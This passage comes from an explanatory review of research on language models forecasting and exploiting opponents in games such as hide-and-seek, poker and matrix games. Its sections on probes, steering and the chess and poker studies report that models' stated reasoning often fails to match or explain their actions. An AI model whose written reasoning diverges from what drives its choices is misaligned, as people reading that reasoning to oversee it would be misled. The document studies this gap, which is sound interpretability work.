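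The first experiment tested whether stating more about the opponent improves forecasts. On 216 decisions from 24 ten-round matches, GPT-5.4 either forecast only the opponent's next pick or also reported what the opponent expected GPT-5.4 to do. Its root-mean-square forecast error, which gives large misses extra weight, was about 25 percentage points without the belief report and 24 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The reported beliefs were off by about 16 points, whereas answering 50% every time would have given an error of about 11.

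The histories contained enough information for better forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained a predictor for this task, and its typical error on the same observations was 14 points, although it had the advantage of training on similar matches. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 didn't consistently do better when asked for a further layer of belief or shown its own earlier answers.

Xie and colleagues then supplied the opponent's true belief. In hide-and-seek, a hider who expects the seeker to pick 1 will tend to pick 0, so a seeker who knows that expectation can pick 0 too. On 54 decisions from six matches, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) using its own report of the opponent's belief and 52 times (96.3%) using the true one. Its average regret, the expected payoff lost by not choosing the best action, fell by 0.19 points per decision.

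The improvement depended on the belief being correct. True beliefs reduced regret by 0.30 points per decision compared with beliefs taken from other matches. When GPT-5.4 was given the opponent's exact rules and its own earlier calculations, it computed the opponent's next-action probability almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. Its main difficulty was therefore working out from the history what kind of opponent it faced and what that opponent currently believed.

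This distinction helps explain SAGE's results, because its language model only had to use a ready-made estimate of the opponent's style. A language model that writes its own opponent model must also make that estimate, and asking it to state a belief doesn't make this easier. The evidence is limited, though. The supplied-belief test used only six matches, and the histories were fixed, so GPT-5.4's choices could not affect what happened next.

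### Opponent reading and old notes in poker

Poker provides weaker evidence, but from more realistic play. In June 2026, *Poker Arena* reported results for seven language models that played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. It scored them on nine skills, including opponent reading. Half of the opponent-reading score measures how differently a model plays against different opponents. For the other half, a panel of three language models grades the player's written reasoning and gives full marks for naming an opponent, describing a specific tendency and adjusting to it.

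Grok 4 had the best opponent-reading score, 0.46 out of 1, but finished second, winning 3,705 chips to Claude Opus 4.6's 15,730. This is only mild evidence against the value of reading opponents, since second among seven is a good result and only Claude's winnings were clearly above zero. Specific descriptions also raise the score whether or not they are true, because the graders saw the written reasoning but had no record of how the opponent played. GENSTRAT, another test of game-playing language models, also found no association between talk about the opponent and higher winning margins.

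*Poker Arena* also tested saved notes with three of the models. Each model played ten pairs of ten-hand sessions, starting one session in each pair with notes from an earlier tournament and the other with an empty notebook. The old notes raised GPT-5.4's result by 114.6 chips per session but lowered Kimi K2's by 109.4 and Claude's by 42.5. None of these differences was statistically significant. The paper suggests that Kimi K2 relied too much on its old notes and too little on the current game, but with only ten pairs of sessions, its worse result may be due to chance.

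The test provides little evidence about taking notes during a game, because it compared starting with old notes to starting with none. Unlike notes taken during the game, a note from an earlier tournament could describe someone else, because players' aliases were fixed only within a session. Even if it describes the right player, the habit it records may have changed.

### What happens when people state their beliefs

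Economists have asked a similar question about people. They often ask participants what they expect an opponent to do, and they need to know whether asking changes how the participants play.

Croson (2000) had groups of four decide how much to contribute to a common fund, which benefited the group but cost the contributor money. People who had to guess the others' contributions gave less than people who did not, although the difference had largely disappeared by the end. Wilcox and Feltovich, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000), ran a similar experiment and found no such effect. Gächter and Renner later found that guessing made people contribute more.

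*Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) reports the human experiment closest to hide-and-seek. Pairs of students played 36 rounds in which one chose "up" or "down" and the other chose "left" or "right". The up/down player received 19 units for up and left, 1 unit for down and right, and nothing otherwise. The left/right player received 1 unit whenever the up/down player received nothing. One group only played, a second also guessed the opponent's next choice without being paid for accuracy, and a third also gave a probability for that choice and could earn up to 10 cents for an accurate answer.

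Asking for a paid probability changed how up/down players chose in the first 12 rounds, but had no detectable effect on them over the whole game. It had no detectable effect on left/right players, and the unpaid guess had none on either group. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the prospect of winning 19 units draws people to "up", and that stating a belief makes them think about whether the opponent will cooperate.

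They also used a learning model to estimate what the up/down players initially expected. Those who gave no beliefs started as if the opponent had an 89% chance of choosing left, but only 40% of their opponents did so in the first round. Those who gave paid probabilities started at 45%, and the actual share was 35%. The players who gave no beliefs took about 20 rounds to catch up. In the version published in 2009, Rutström and Wilcox propose that stating beliefs may substitute for experience.

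But more realistic expectations don't necessarily lead to better choices. If the opponent chooses left with probability *p*, "up" pays 19*p* on average and "down" pays 1 − *p*, so "up" is better in a single round whenever *p* is above 5%. It is therefore the best response whether a player expects left 89% or 45% of the time. A player might still choose "down" to avoid teaching the opponent to go right, but Rutström and Wilcox tested whether choices changed, not whether players earned more.

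The effect of stating beliefs also depends on the type of game. Hoffmann (2016), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, compared people who stated beliefs while choosing their actions with people who learned only afterwards that they would have to state them. Stating beliefs while choosing led to more equilibrium play in games solvable by repeatedly ruling out inferior strategies, but to less in those that also had a symmetric outcome outside the equilibrium.

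People also often fail to act on the beliefs they state. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker had participants play 14 games with three actions per player and state what they expected the opponent to do. Participants failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing actions. In Hoffmann's experiment, people's actions were more consistent with their stated beliefs when they gave both at the same time, perhaps because stating a belief led some people to revise both it and their choice. Wolff and Folli (2024) found that people act against their stated beliefs more often when they are less certain of them.

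These experiments show that stating a belief can change play even when no one else reads it, but they are an imperfect guide to language models. A person who isn't asked for a belief can still think about the opponent before acting. A language model that must answer with a single action, with its reasoning turned off, has much less opportunity to do so, which could make the effect of a written forecast larger. But a small language model usually misreads instructions and fills out forms incorrectly more often than a person does. We therefore can't predict from the human results how large the effect on a language model will be, or even whether it will be positive.

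### Would stronger models or better training help?

One could object that these are faults of particular models, and that a stronger or better-trained model would forecast well and use its forecasts properly. Results from GPT-5.4 partly support this. In a separate test of 162 answers, its stated best reply always fitted its own forecast, whereas Qwen2.5-7B's often did not. GPT-5.4 already has stronger successors, which may also be better at inferring what an opponent believes.

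Size alone did not help within the Qwen2.5 family. Against the level-2 opponent, the 3B model lost 4.9 points per match as a seeker and 11.1 as a hider, while the 72B model lost 13.0 and 16.1. These models are several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

Xie and colleagues also trained models, mostly Qwen2.5-7B. After training on examples of good replies, Qwen2.5-7B improved its action-only results against the level-2 opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match as a seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as a hider. Tossing a coin would do about as well, so the model may mainly have become less predictable, and this large gain doesn't show that it learned to understand its opponent. The trained model still lost 14.7 points per match as a hider against GPT-5.4.

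A version trained with the structured format also made poor forecasts. On a small set of recorded histories, its typical error fell from 41 to 36 percentage points, but always answering 50% would have given an error of 23.

When the model was told what kind of opponent it faced, training it directly on the opponent's action probabilities cut its typical error from 28 points to 10. A version that also had to write out the opponent's internal state made much worse forecasts, perhaps because its answer was longer and harder to produce. On a later set of matches, removing the description of the opponent raised the probabilities-only model's error from 11 points to 23.

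Xie and colleagues then continued training with the description missing from half the examples. When the model had only the history of play, its typical error was 18 points, compared with 22 for a version that had always seen the description. Forecasts improved for level-1 and level-2 opponents but got worse for level 0. Against level 2, they were still not clearly better than answering 50% every time. Training can therefore improve inference, but it didn't do so reliably in this experiment.

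Better forecasts may also raise payoffs. In an earlier experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a model to predict the opponent's next pick and had a separate program convert each prediction into an action, which removed the risk of a bad conversion. Against opponents of levels 3 to 5, the average payoff rose from −9.4 to +0.3, still only about as good as tossing a coin.

Consistency was not enough for good play in another training run. Xie and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for accurate probabilities and for making its forecast, stated reply and action agree. By the end, each step followed from the one before it more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%, and the model lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

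## Whether the stated model is the one the system acts on

Suppose a seeker in hide-and-seek writes that the hider picks 1 about 70% of the time, so the seeker will pick 1 in every round. But the seeker's picks actually alternate between 0 and 1. The forecast then does not help the seeker play, and a researcher can't learn from it why the seeker made those picks. A hider who trusts the stated plan will pick 0 every time, expecting to win every round, but will win only half of them.

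The argument for writing down an opponent model depends on the words influencing the system's choice, and the argument for reading one depends on the words describing whatever influenced that choice. Both arguments fail if the system acts on something other than the stated model. The network could compute a better estimate of the opponent than it states, or it could make little use of any estimate when it chooses. In 2026, Sobotka and colleagues looked for both problems in games where they knew every hidden fact.

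### Comparing activations with answers

They used three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and its opponent each choose A or B at the same time, for up to 30 rounds. The prompt shows the payoffs and all past actions. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds. The model has to infer an opponent's card.
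- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon tries to infer the word, and the others try to infer who the chameleon is.

For the matrix games, they also tested whether the model could work out the equilibrium strategies from the payoffs alone, which made five hidden quantities in total.

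The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B or gpt-oss 20B the rules and the history and asked for an action with no explanation. They then trained linear probes on the activations just before that action. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and, where needed, converts the totals into probabilities. They fitted the probes' weights on 65% of the games without changing the network itself, used 15% to choose settings such as which layer to read, and tested the probes on the remaining 20%. They also asked the models questions in words, such as how likely the opponent was to choose each action.

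The probe beat the model's own answers on four quantities: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. For the equilibrium, the model's own answers were worse than always giving the average value.

The exception was the secret word. Each category in The Chameleon has its own list of 16 words, and the researchers judged that a simple trained probe could not handle them. Instead, they compared the activations with the network's numerical representation of each candidate word. This method was not trained for accuracy, so its poor result may reflect the method more than the network.

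This exception also suggests a weakness in the other four comparisons. The probes learned from many games labeled with the correct answers, but the model answered in words without such training. Suppose an opponent has chosen A in each of the first three rounds. Given how the researchers drew the strategies, the true probability of A in such cases averages 80%, and a probe can learn this from its training games. The model had to state the opponent's "most likely policy", which after three As is to choose A 100% of the time. It could therefore answer correctly and still score worse than the probe.

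### Does the probe do the work itself?

A probe might also compute the hidden quantity from observations that the network only stores. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the facts in the prompt, such as past actions, payoffs and the round number. If this predictor did as well as the probe, the network need not have inferred anything.

For the opponent's strategy, this control did almost as well as the probe, because a good estimate requires little more than counting past actions. For the equilibrium, it did no better than chance, while the probe did much better. The formula for an equilibrium shows why. Suppose a player in a zero-sum game earns *a* if both players choose A, *b* if only the player does, *c* if only the opponent does, and *d* if both choose B. When neither player has a single best action, the player's equilibrium probability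 of choosing A is

(*d* − *c*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*).

A linear predictor can add up weighted payoffs but can't divide one sum by another, so the network must have done part of the calculation. When the prompt described two types of opponent, the probe again succeeded in identifying which one the model faced, and the control again failed.

The researchers ran this control only on Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games. In the poker game, the probe itself, rather than the network, might have learned how the other players tend to bet with each card. The evidence that the network encodes information missing from its stated model is therefore stronger for the equilibrium and the opponent's type than for the opponent's card.

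### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues also tested how well the models used the information in their activations. In 1,000 matrix games, they worked out the best response to the belief the probe decoded. They then compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play, which they represented by the probabilities the model gave to A and B. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of the games. They found the same pattern when they used the beliefs the models stated in words.

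The 95% figure counts small losses as well as large ones. It includes cases where a model gives the better action a probability of 0.99, because always choosing that action would earn slightly more. Other figures better show the size of the loss. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, and best-responding to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. If random play earned 5 points a round and perfect play 6, Llama would earn about 5.34 and the best response to its decoded belief about 5.98.

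Some of this loss has causes other than failing to use an opponent model. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In a sample prompt, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's action, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A player can choose B correctly without knowing anything about the opponent.

Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to its decoded belief, but usually gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first. Even an accurate written account of the opponent would leave out this influence on Llama's choices.

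### Changing the belief

To test whether an internal belief affects the action, a researcher can change the belief and see whether the action changes. Sobotka and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding numbers to the activations while the network runs. A probe's weights show which changes to the activations would raise its estimate, for example of how often the opponent chooses A. The researchers added a multiple of these weights to the activations, recorded the model's new action probabilities, and compared these with its probabilities against an opponent that actually played that way.

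In the matrix games, steering moved the model's play towards this target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, steering did no better than chance for gpt-oss 20B. It also had no reliable effect in The Chameleon, but there the researchers had to use the same untrained method that had done badly at finding the secret word.

The internal belief therefore has some influence on play in the matrix games, but apparently not much. The network may estimate the opponent well but convert that estimate into actions badly, or it may act on a more complex representation of the opponent that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues argue that either way, the network fails to make full use of accurate information. The difference matters to someone who wants to know why the model made a move, because if the network acts on a more complex representation, the probe and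 the model's statement may both fail to describe it.

The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' action probabilities a lot and partly corrected the bias towards A, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, Xie and colleagues found that supplying true beliefs clearly improved GPT-5.4's choices. GPT-5.4 is a stronger model, and hide-and-seek only requires the player to match or avoid the opponent's likely pick. In a matrix game with arbitrary payoffs, the player also has to calculate what each action is worth.

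In another test, some models played well without seeming to identify their opponent. The prompt described two possible types of opponent. When it gave each type's strategy, probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When it gave only each type's payoffs, the model first had to work out how each type would play, and the probes' accuracy fell, sometimes almost to chance. Yet in a version of this harder task, Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time and Qwen3 32B 86%, more often than when the prompt gave the strategies. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen directly from the payoffs and the opponent's past actions. If so, a statement such as "I think this is the second type" would not explain the choice, even if it were true.

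Newer models are better at acting on their stated beliefs. In two-action games, best-responding to its own stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of trials, though this rose to 28.1% with three actions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lost the bias towards particular letters. Sobotka and colleagues could not test whether these models' activations contain more information about an opponent than their stated beliefs do, because the companies that run the models don't give outside researchers access to the activations.

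### What a probe shows about belief

Researchers train a probe to predict the truth, so it finds the most accurate estimate it can extract from a network's activations. The network may not use that estimate to choose its action. Suppose a network contains a precise estimate of how often the opponent chooses A, but selects its action using only a rough estimate that the opponent favors A. A probe would recover the precise estimate. If the network's output stated that the opponent favors A, that statement would be less accurate than the probe's estimate but would better explain the action.

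The accuracy of a probe therefore can't show whether a model's statement is faithful to its reasons. Sobotka and colleagues similarly warn against using the gap between probes and answers to measure how much an internal belief influences play. They use "belief" in the game-theory sense of an estimate of a hidden fact that matters to the decision. This usage leaves open whether the network believes things as a person does.

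They kept their probes linear for two reasons. A more complex probe could do more of the inference itself and so reveal less about the network. Also, each part of the network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so later parts can easily use anything a linear probe can recover. This makes it more surprising that the models used the information so poorly, but it isn't evidence that they used the information.

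In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, before the model's upcoming action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. We would expect this order if the belief helped to produce the action, although both could also depend on some earlier calculation.

The researchers also used activations recorded before the action to predict what the model would say about its opponent if asked. These predictions were more accurate than predictions of the truth about the opponent. Much of the information behind the model's answer is therefore already present when it chooses an action, so the answer is not simply made up afterward. This result again leaves open whether that information affects the choice.

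### How beliefs drift during a match

A player's opponent model should also change by the right amount as new evidence comes in. In one prompt, Sobotka and colleagues describe two types of opponent that choose between A and B. Type 1 chooses A with probability 0.28, and Type 2 chooses it with probability 0.63.

Suppose a player thinks both types are equally likely, and the opponent then chooses B. Type 1 is 0.72 / 0.37 = 1.95 times as likely as type 2 to choose B. The player updates the odds using Bayes' rule, which multiplies them by this ratio. The odds in favour of type 1 rise from 1 to 1.95, a probability of 66%. If the opponent chooses A in the next round, the ratio is 0.28 / 0.63 = 0.44, so the odds fall to 0.86 and the probability to 46%.

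The researchers measured updates as changes in the logarithm of the odds, so that each new piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. After the opponent chooses B, the correct update is ln 1.95 = 0.67, whatever the player believed before. If a model moved from 50% to 58%, its update would be ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32, about half the correct amount.

For each round, they compared the models' updates with the correct ones across 800 games. The correlation between the two is called the Bayesian coherence coefficient. A coefficient of 1 means that the model's updates are exactly proportional to the correct ones. A model whose updates were always half the correct size would therefore also score 1, so the researchers also reported the slope of the line relating the two sets of updates, which would be 0.5 for that model.

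Early in a match, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated ones. But the coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games, and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. In the matrix games, Llama's slope also fell from about 1 to well below it, so later actions by the opponent changed its beliefs too little. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in the same way, but more slowly.

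In round 15, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to recover from Llama's activations, so Llama had not simply lost information about recent events. Another possible explanation is that the network tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action, rather than adding up the evidence for each type. A new action changes a running average less as the match goes on, but under Bayes' rule it should always change the log odds by the same amount.

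### When the action contradicts the reasoning

In most of these tests, the models gave an action without any written reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning, a reader can check whether the action follows from it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten, reasoned that its cards were weak and folding was best, and then raised.

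GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models, scoring how well the action followed from the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B in Leduc hold'em to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini in limit Texas hold'em. If the grader had used only 0s and 2s, these scores would mean that the action contradicted the reasoning in about 24% and 6% of cases.

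With only 20 pieces of reasoning per model, one or two cases can noticeably change a score. The grader may also have missed contradictions. It gave full marks to all 20 examples of expert-style reasoning used to check it, but this mainly shows that it can recognise good reasoning.

The weakest model, Qwen2.5-3B, seems to have been held back more by wrong reasoning than by actions that contradicted its reasoning. In Leduc hold'em, it scored 1.53 for consistency but only 0.18 out of 2 for getting the facts of the game right. Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on expert-style reasoning and rewarded it for good moves. Its consistency in Leduc hold'em rose from 1.68 to 1.90, but it still lost to the equilibrium program CFR+.

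### Whether consistent reasoning explains the action

Even if an action fits the stated reasoning, the reasoning may not explain it. A system could write "This opponent is aggressive" before folding a weak hand, calling with a medium one or setting a trap with a strong one, and the sentence could justify any of these actions.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested how much explanations reveal about particular moves. GPT-4.1-mini chose moves in endgame puzzles and explained them. Parfenova removed the passages that named the move, then asked another model to identify the chosen move from the position and the remaining explanation. The table shows how often two models identified the move across 50 puzzles.

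| Model guessing the move | Position only | Position and explanation without the move | Position and full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.7% | 7.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanations helped a lot, but mostly because they named the move. Without the move, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. This is only moderate evidence that the explanations were empty, because all the models were poor at chess. Llama failed to give a readable move about half the time when it saw only the position. GPT-4.1-mini solved only about 8% of the puzzles, so it may not have had much sound reasoning to report.

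Parfenova also found that an explanation can influence a choice even when it is unrelated to the position. Qwen2.5-32B ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles when it saw only the position, but in 26% when it also saw a short explanation from a different puzzle. A false note about an opponent might mislead a player in the same way.

Xie and colleagues tested more directly whether an AI system acts on its stated model of the opponent, using hide-and-seek. In the answers of a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, they filled in the part that stated what the opponent expected, using either the opponent's true belief or a belief from a different match. Qwen then completed the rest of each answer. Only 62 of 600 actions differed between the two versions, and Qwen chose the best action equally often in both.

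The beliefs could be expected to differ somewhat without changing the action, since two beliefs can lead to the same best response. But if the model had used the stated belief well, it should have chosen better with true beliefs than with false ones, as GPT-5.4 did. The result applies to one small model.

### Reasoning that changes along with behaviour

There is also evidence that stated reasoning reflects what matters to a model's choices. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking an opponent who did nothing, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst by doing nothing when attacked. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Each model also kept a log of its reasons that its opponent could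 not see.

In the basic version, two players did not know how long the game would last, and 65% of games ended in an attack. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, and the stated reasons changed along with the behaviour:

- With a third player, attacks rose to 81.3% of games. The share of log entries about striking first or avoiding the worst outcome rose from 27.9% to 34.4%.
- When the players knew that the game would last ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. Entries that reasoned backwards from the last round rose from 1.2% to 27.3%. The argument is that a player has nothing to lose by attacking in the last round, so both should expect an attack then, which removes the reason for peace in the round before, and so on back to the start.
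- When the players could send each other public messages, attacks fell to 42.5% of games. Entries about trust and signalling rose from 5.1% to 14.0%.

The 27.3% figure is compatible with most attackers having reasoned backwards from the last round, although it doesn't show that they did. Every game in this condition ended in an attack, but many of the log entries came from peaceful rounds or from players who were attacked. By Chupilkin's counts, only about 31% of the entries in these games accompanied an attack.

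These results suggest that logs can help a researcher see which features of a game matter to the models, but the logs are weaker evidence about what caused any single action. A model that has just read that the game lasts ten rounds can write about the last round even if something else made it attack. The prompt also listed the action before the reasoning, so if the models answered in that order, they wrote each explanation after making the choice. Later choices could still depend on earlier entries, because each model saw its own log in the next round. But in the basic version, 51 of the 52 games that ended in an attack did so in the first round, when the log was still empty. Some models may have reasoned privately before they answered, but the logs don't include that reasoning. Chupilkin likewise warns against treating the logs as direct access to a model's mental states.

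Researchers also disagree about what counts as modelling an opponent. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), two language models classified the reasons that others gave for their moves in repeated games. One counted only explicit hypotheses as opponent modelling, such as that the opponent was copying the player's last move. The other counted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past actions. The first standard could exclude an opponent model that a player uses but doesn't state, while the second could include a simple reaction to the last round.

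If models write accurately about their opponents and act on what they write, we would expect more of this reasoning to go with better results. *GENSTRAT* (2026) found no such link, which is some evidence that what models write is inaccurate, that they don't act on it, or both. The evidence is stronger because reasoning about hidden information and planning ahead did go with larger winning margins in the games that most required them. However, the study did not test whether models could work out an opponent's habits over repeated play, so the models may have had little evidence about how their opponents played.

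## The case that an opponent who reads the explanation gains from it

Suppose the seeker writes "you pick 1 about 70% of the time, so I pick 1", and the hider can see it. The hider switches to 0, and the seeker, who was earning 0.4 points a round on average, now loses 1 point every round.

The first half of the seeker's sentence reveals only the hider's own habit. The hider can respond by tossing a coin, which cuts the seeker's payoff to 0. The second half hurts the seeker more because it reveals what the seeker will do, so the hider can win every round. Leaving out the plan gives the seeker limited protection, though, because a hider who knows the seeker's estimate can work out the seeker's best response to it.

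### How much risk of disclosure a player can afford

The seeker may not know whether the hider can read its reasoning. Let *d* be the probability, in any given round, that the hider reads the plan and counters it. Otherwise the hider keeps its habit. The seeker's average payoff from picking 1 is

0.4(1 − *d*) − *d* = 0.4 − 1.4*d*.

This is above zero only if *d* is below 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29. If *d* is higher, the seeker does better by tossing a coin, which earns 0. The limit is this low because one countered round loses as much as two and a half rounds of successful exploitation win on average.

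For a hider who picks 1 with any probability *q* above one half, the seeker gains 2*q* − 1 a round when the hider doesn't counter. Exploiting the habit then pays only if

*d* < (2*q* − 1) / 2*q*.

| How often the hider picks 1 | Seeker's gain per round if not countered | Highest *d* at which exploiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.44 |
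| 100% | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the opponent's habit is weak. Even against a hider who otherwise always picks 1, the seeker should not exploit the habit if the hider is more likely than not to read the plan and counter it.

Hedging doesn't change the break-even point of 0.29 in this game, because a seeker who picks 1 only 75% of the time halves both its gain from the habit and its loss when the hider counters. In games with more kinds of decision, a player can choose departures from equilibrium that gain a lot and risk little. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a method for this called the restricted Nash response. The method assumes that the opponent follows a fixed habit with probability *p* and plays a best response the rest of the time, which is the mixture above with *p* = 1 − *d*.

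The calculation also assumes that the seeker never notices the change. A hider who picks 1 with probability 0.7 would pick 0 four times in a row less than 1% of the time, so an attentive seeker should soon suspect a change. If the hider saw the plan only once, the seeker can limit its losses to a few points by changing its plan. But if the hider can read everything the seeker writes, it will also see the new plan.

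### What an explanation can give away

Besides a player's planned action, an explanation can reveal the evidence the player relies on, its hidden information, and its mistakes about the opponent. If a seeker writes that it judges the hider by the last ten rounds, the hider knows how long to keep up a false habit.

A three-card game in *GENSTRAT* shows how much a player could gain by learning what its opponent believes about it. The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen, so the other player must hold the jack or the king. In equilibrium, that player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. Since the jack and king are equally likely, 9 bets in 22 are bluffs, and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding.

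GPT-5.4 worked out this equilibrium in its reasoning and folded the queen. Most of the models it met almost never bluffed, so folding was the right choice against them. But an opponent who read that reasoning could bluff with every jack. DeepSeek V3.1 assumed that half of all bets were bluffs, so it called every time. An opponent who knew this would never bluff and would bet only with the king.

The players could not see each other's reasoning, and at least one of them lost chips as a result. GPT-6 Astra bluffed with the jack against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called with the queen, and lost six chips with each bluff. With information about how Llama played the queen, it could have avoided these losses.

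A player's hidden information may be the hardest thing to keep out of an explanation, because good reasoning often depends on it. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested whether language models keep secrets while negotiating with each other. In one version, the instructions identified the sensitive information, and in the other, the models had to work out what was sensitive. Leakage rates were only 4.1 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the instructions identified it. Others in the negotiation would see what these models revealed. Reasoning that a model writes for its own use would probably contain more secrets, since the model has no reason to leave them out.

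### Showing players the whole strategy

*GENSTRAT*, first published in May 2026 and since revised, provides the clearest measurement of what a reader can gain. Its software generates two-player zero-sum betting games by combining random rules for dealing, betting, auctions and looking at hidden cards. In one game, for example, players hold three cards each and can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A language model is very unlikely to have seen any particular game before.

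The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B write programs that played 20 of these games from start to finish. Language models then played against the programs. In some matches, the prompt included the program and a plain-language description of its strategy. In others, the researchers left out both but dealt the same cards. They also checked that the descriptions of Claude's programs were clear enough to use. Readers who had only the descriptions correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 situations sampled.

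The table shows how much each model gained from seeing the strategy, with 95% intervals in brackets. It also shows the models' efficiency in five games where the researchers could calculate the best response exactly. Efficiency runs from 0, the worst possible response to the program, to 1, the best.

| Model | Gain in chips per game | Efficiency with strategy hidden | Efficiency with strategy shown |
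|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.53) | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 (−0.23 to 2.08) | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 (−0.55 to 1.53) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All three | 0.72 (0.19 to 1.30) | | |

The overall gain of 0.72 chips a game is large. In a tournament between the models themselves, 0.78 chips separated GPT-5.4 from the much weaker DeepSeek V3.1. (Both figures are margins, meaning the player's winnings minus the opponent's, so each chip that changes hands counts twice.)

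GPT-5.4 and Claude came about as close to the best response as the experiment could measure, and their values above 1 are due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers tested only with the strategy shown, scored 0.98 and 0.97. Llama's efficiency did not improve, so a weak player may be unable to use even a complete description of its opponent. But the intervals are too wide to establish whether stronger models generally gain more from disclosure.

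This experiment disclosed whole strategies, meaning what each program would do in every situation. A stated opponent model usually reveals much less. An opponent who reads "You fold too often" can guess that the player will bluff more, but not when or with which cards. The programs also could not change strategy when an opponent started to exploit them, whereas a language model might. The loss from disclosure also depends on how exploitable the strategy was to begin with, since an opponent cannot exploit an equilibrium strategy even after learning it.

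Language models may be harder to exploit than these programs were. *GENSTRAT* estimates that a best response to the choices its models made would gain only about 0.06 chips a deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest, if the models otherwise played an equilibrium strategy. The gains are this small even though the models rarely randomized their choices as an equilibrium strategy would, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation, which should make them easier to exploit. The estimates come from games small enough to solve, so larger games could leave more to exploit.

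### Useful reasoning may be costly to show

The same researchers had a language model score 9,778 samples of the players' written reasoning. It gave each sample three scores from 0 to 3, for attention to the opponent, use of the player's own hidden information, and planning ahead. On the opponent scale, a sample got 0 for ignoring the opponent, 1 for mentioning it but treating it as fixed, 2 for predicting its likely action, and 3 for also considering what the opponent expected.

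Only planning ahead and reasoning about hidden information were associated with higher margins. Each extra point for using hidden information was associated with a gain 1.15 chips larger in the games that most depended on it than in other games. For planning ahead, the corresponding difference was 0.93 chips. The pattern held when four language models from three companies scored a smaller set of 869 samples.

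If these associations reflect real benefits, the reasoning that helps a player most is also the most harmful to disclose. To score highly for hidden information, a player must discuss its cards in detail, so an opponent who read the text would learn what they were. But the causation is uncertain, because a player is more likely to discuss its cards when its move depends on them.

### Opponents who see only part of the reasoning

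There seem to be no direct tests in which one language model reads another's reasoning during a competitive game. Experimenters usually keep the reasoning private, as Chupilkin did in the attack game and Saba Imran did in a contest between language models at Coup, a card game about bluffing.

Xie and colleagues came close to testing this when they told GPT-5.4 what its hide-and-seek opponent expected it to do. This in effect disclosed the opponent's model of GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4's better choices hurt the opponent. But GPT-5.4 was given a belief that was guaranteed to be true, whereas an opponent reading real reasoning would have to decide whether to trust it.

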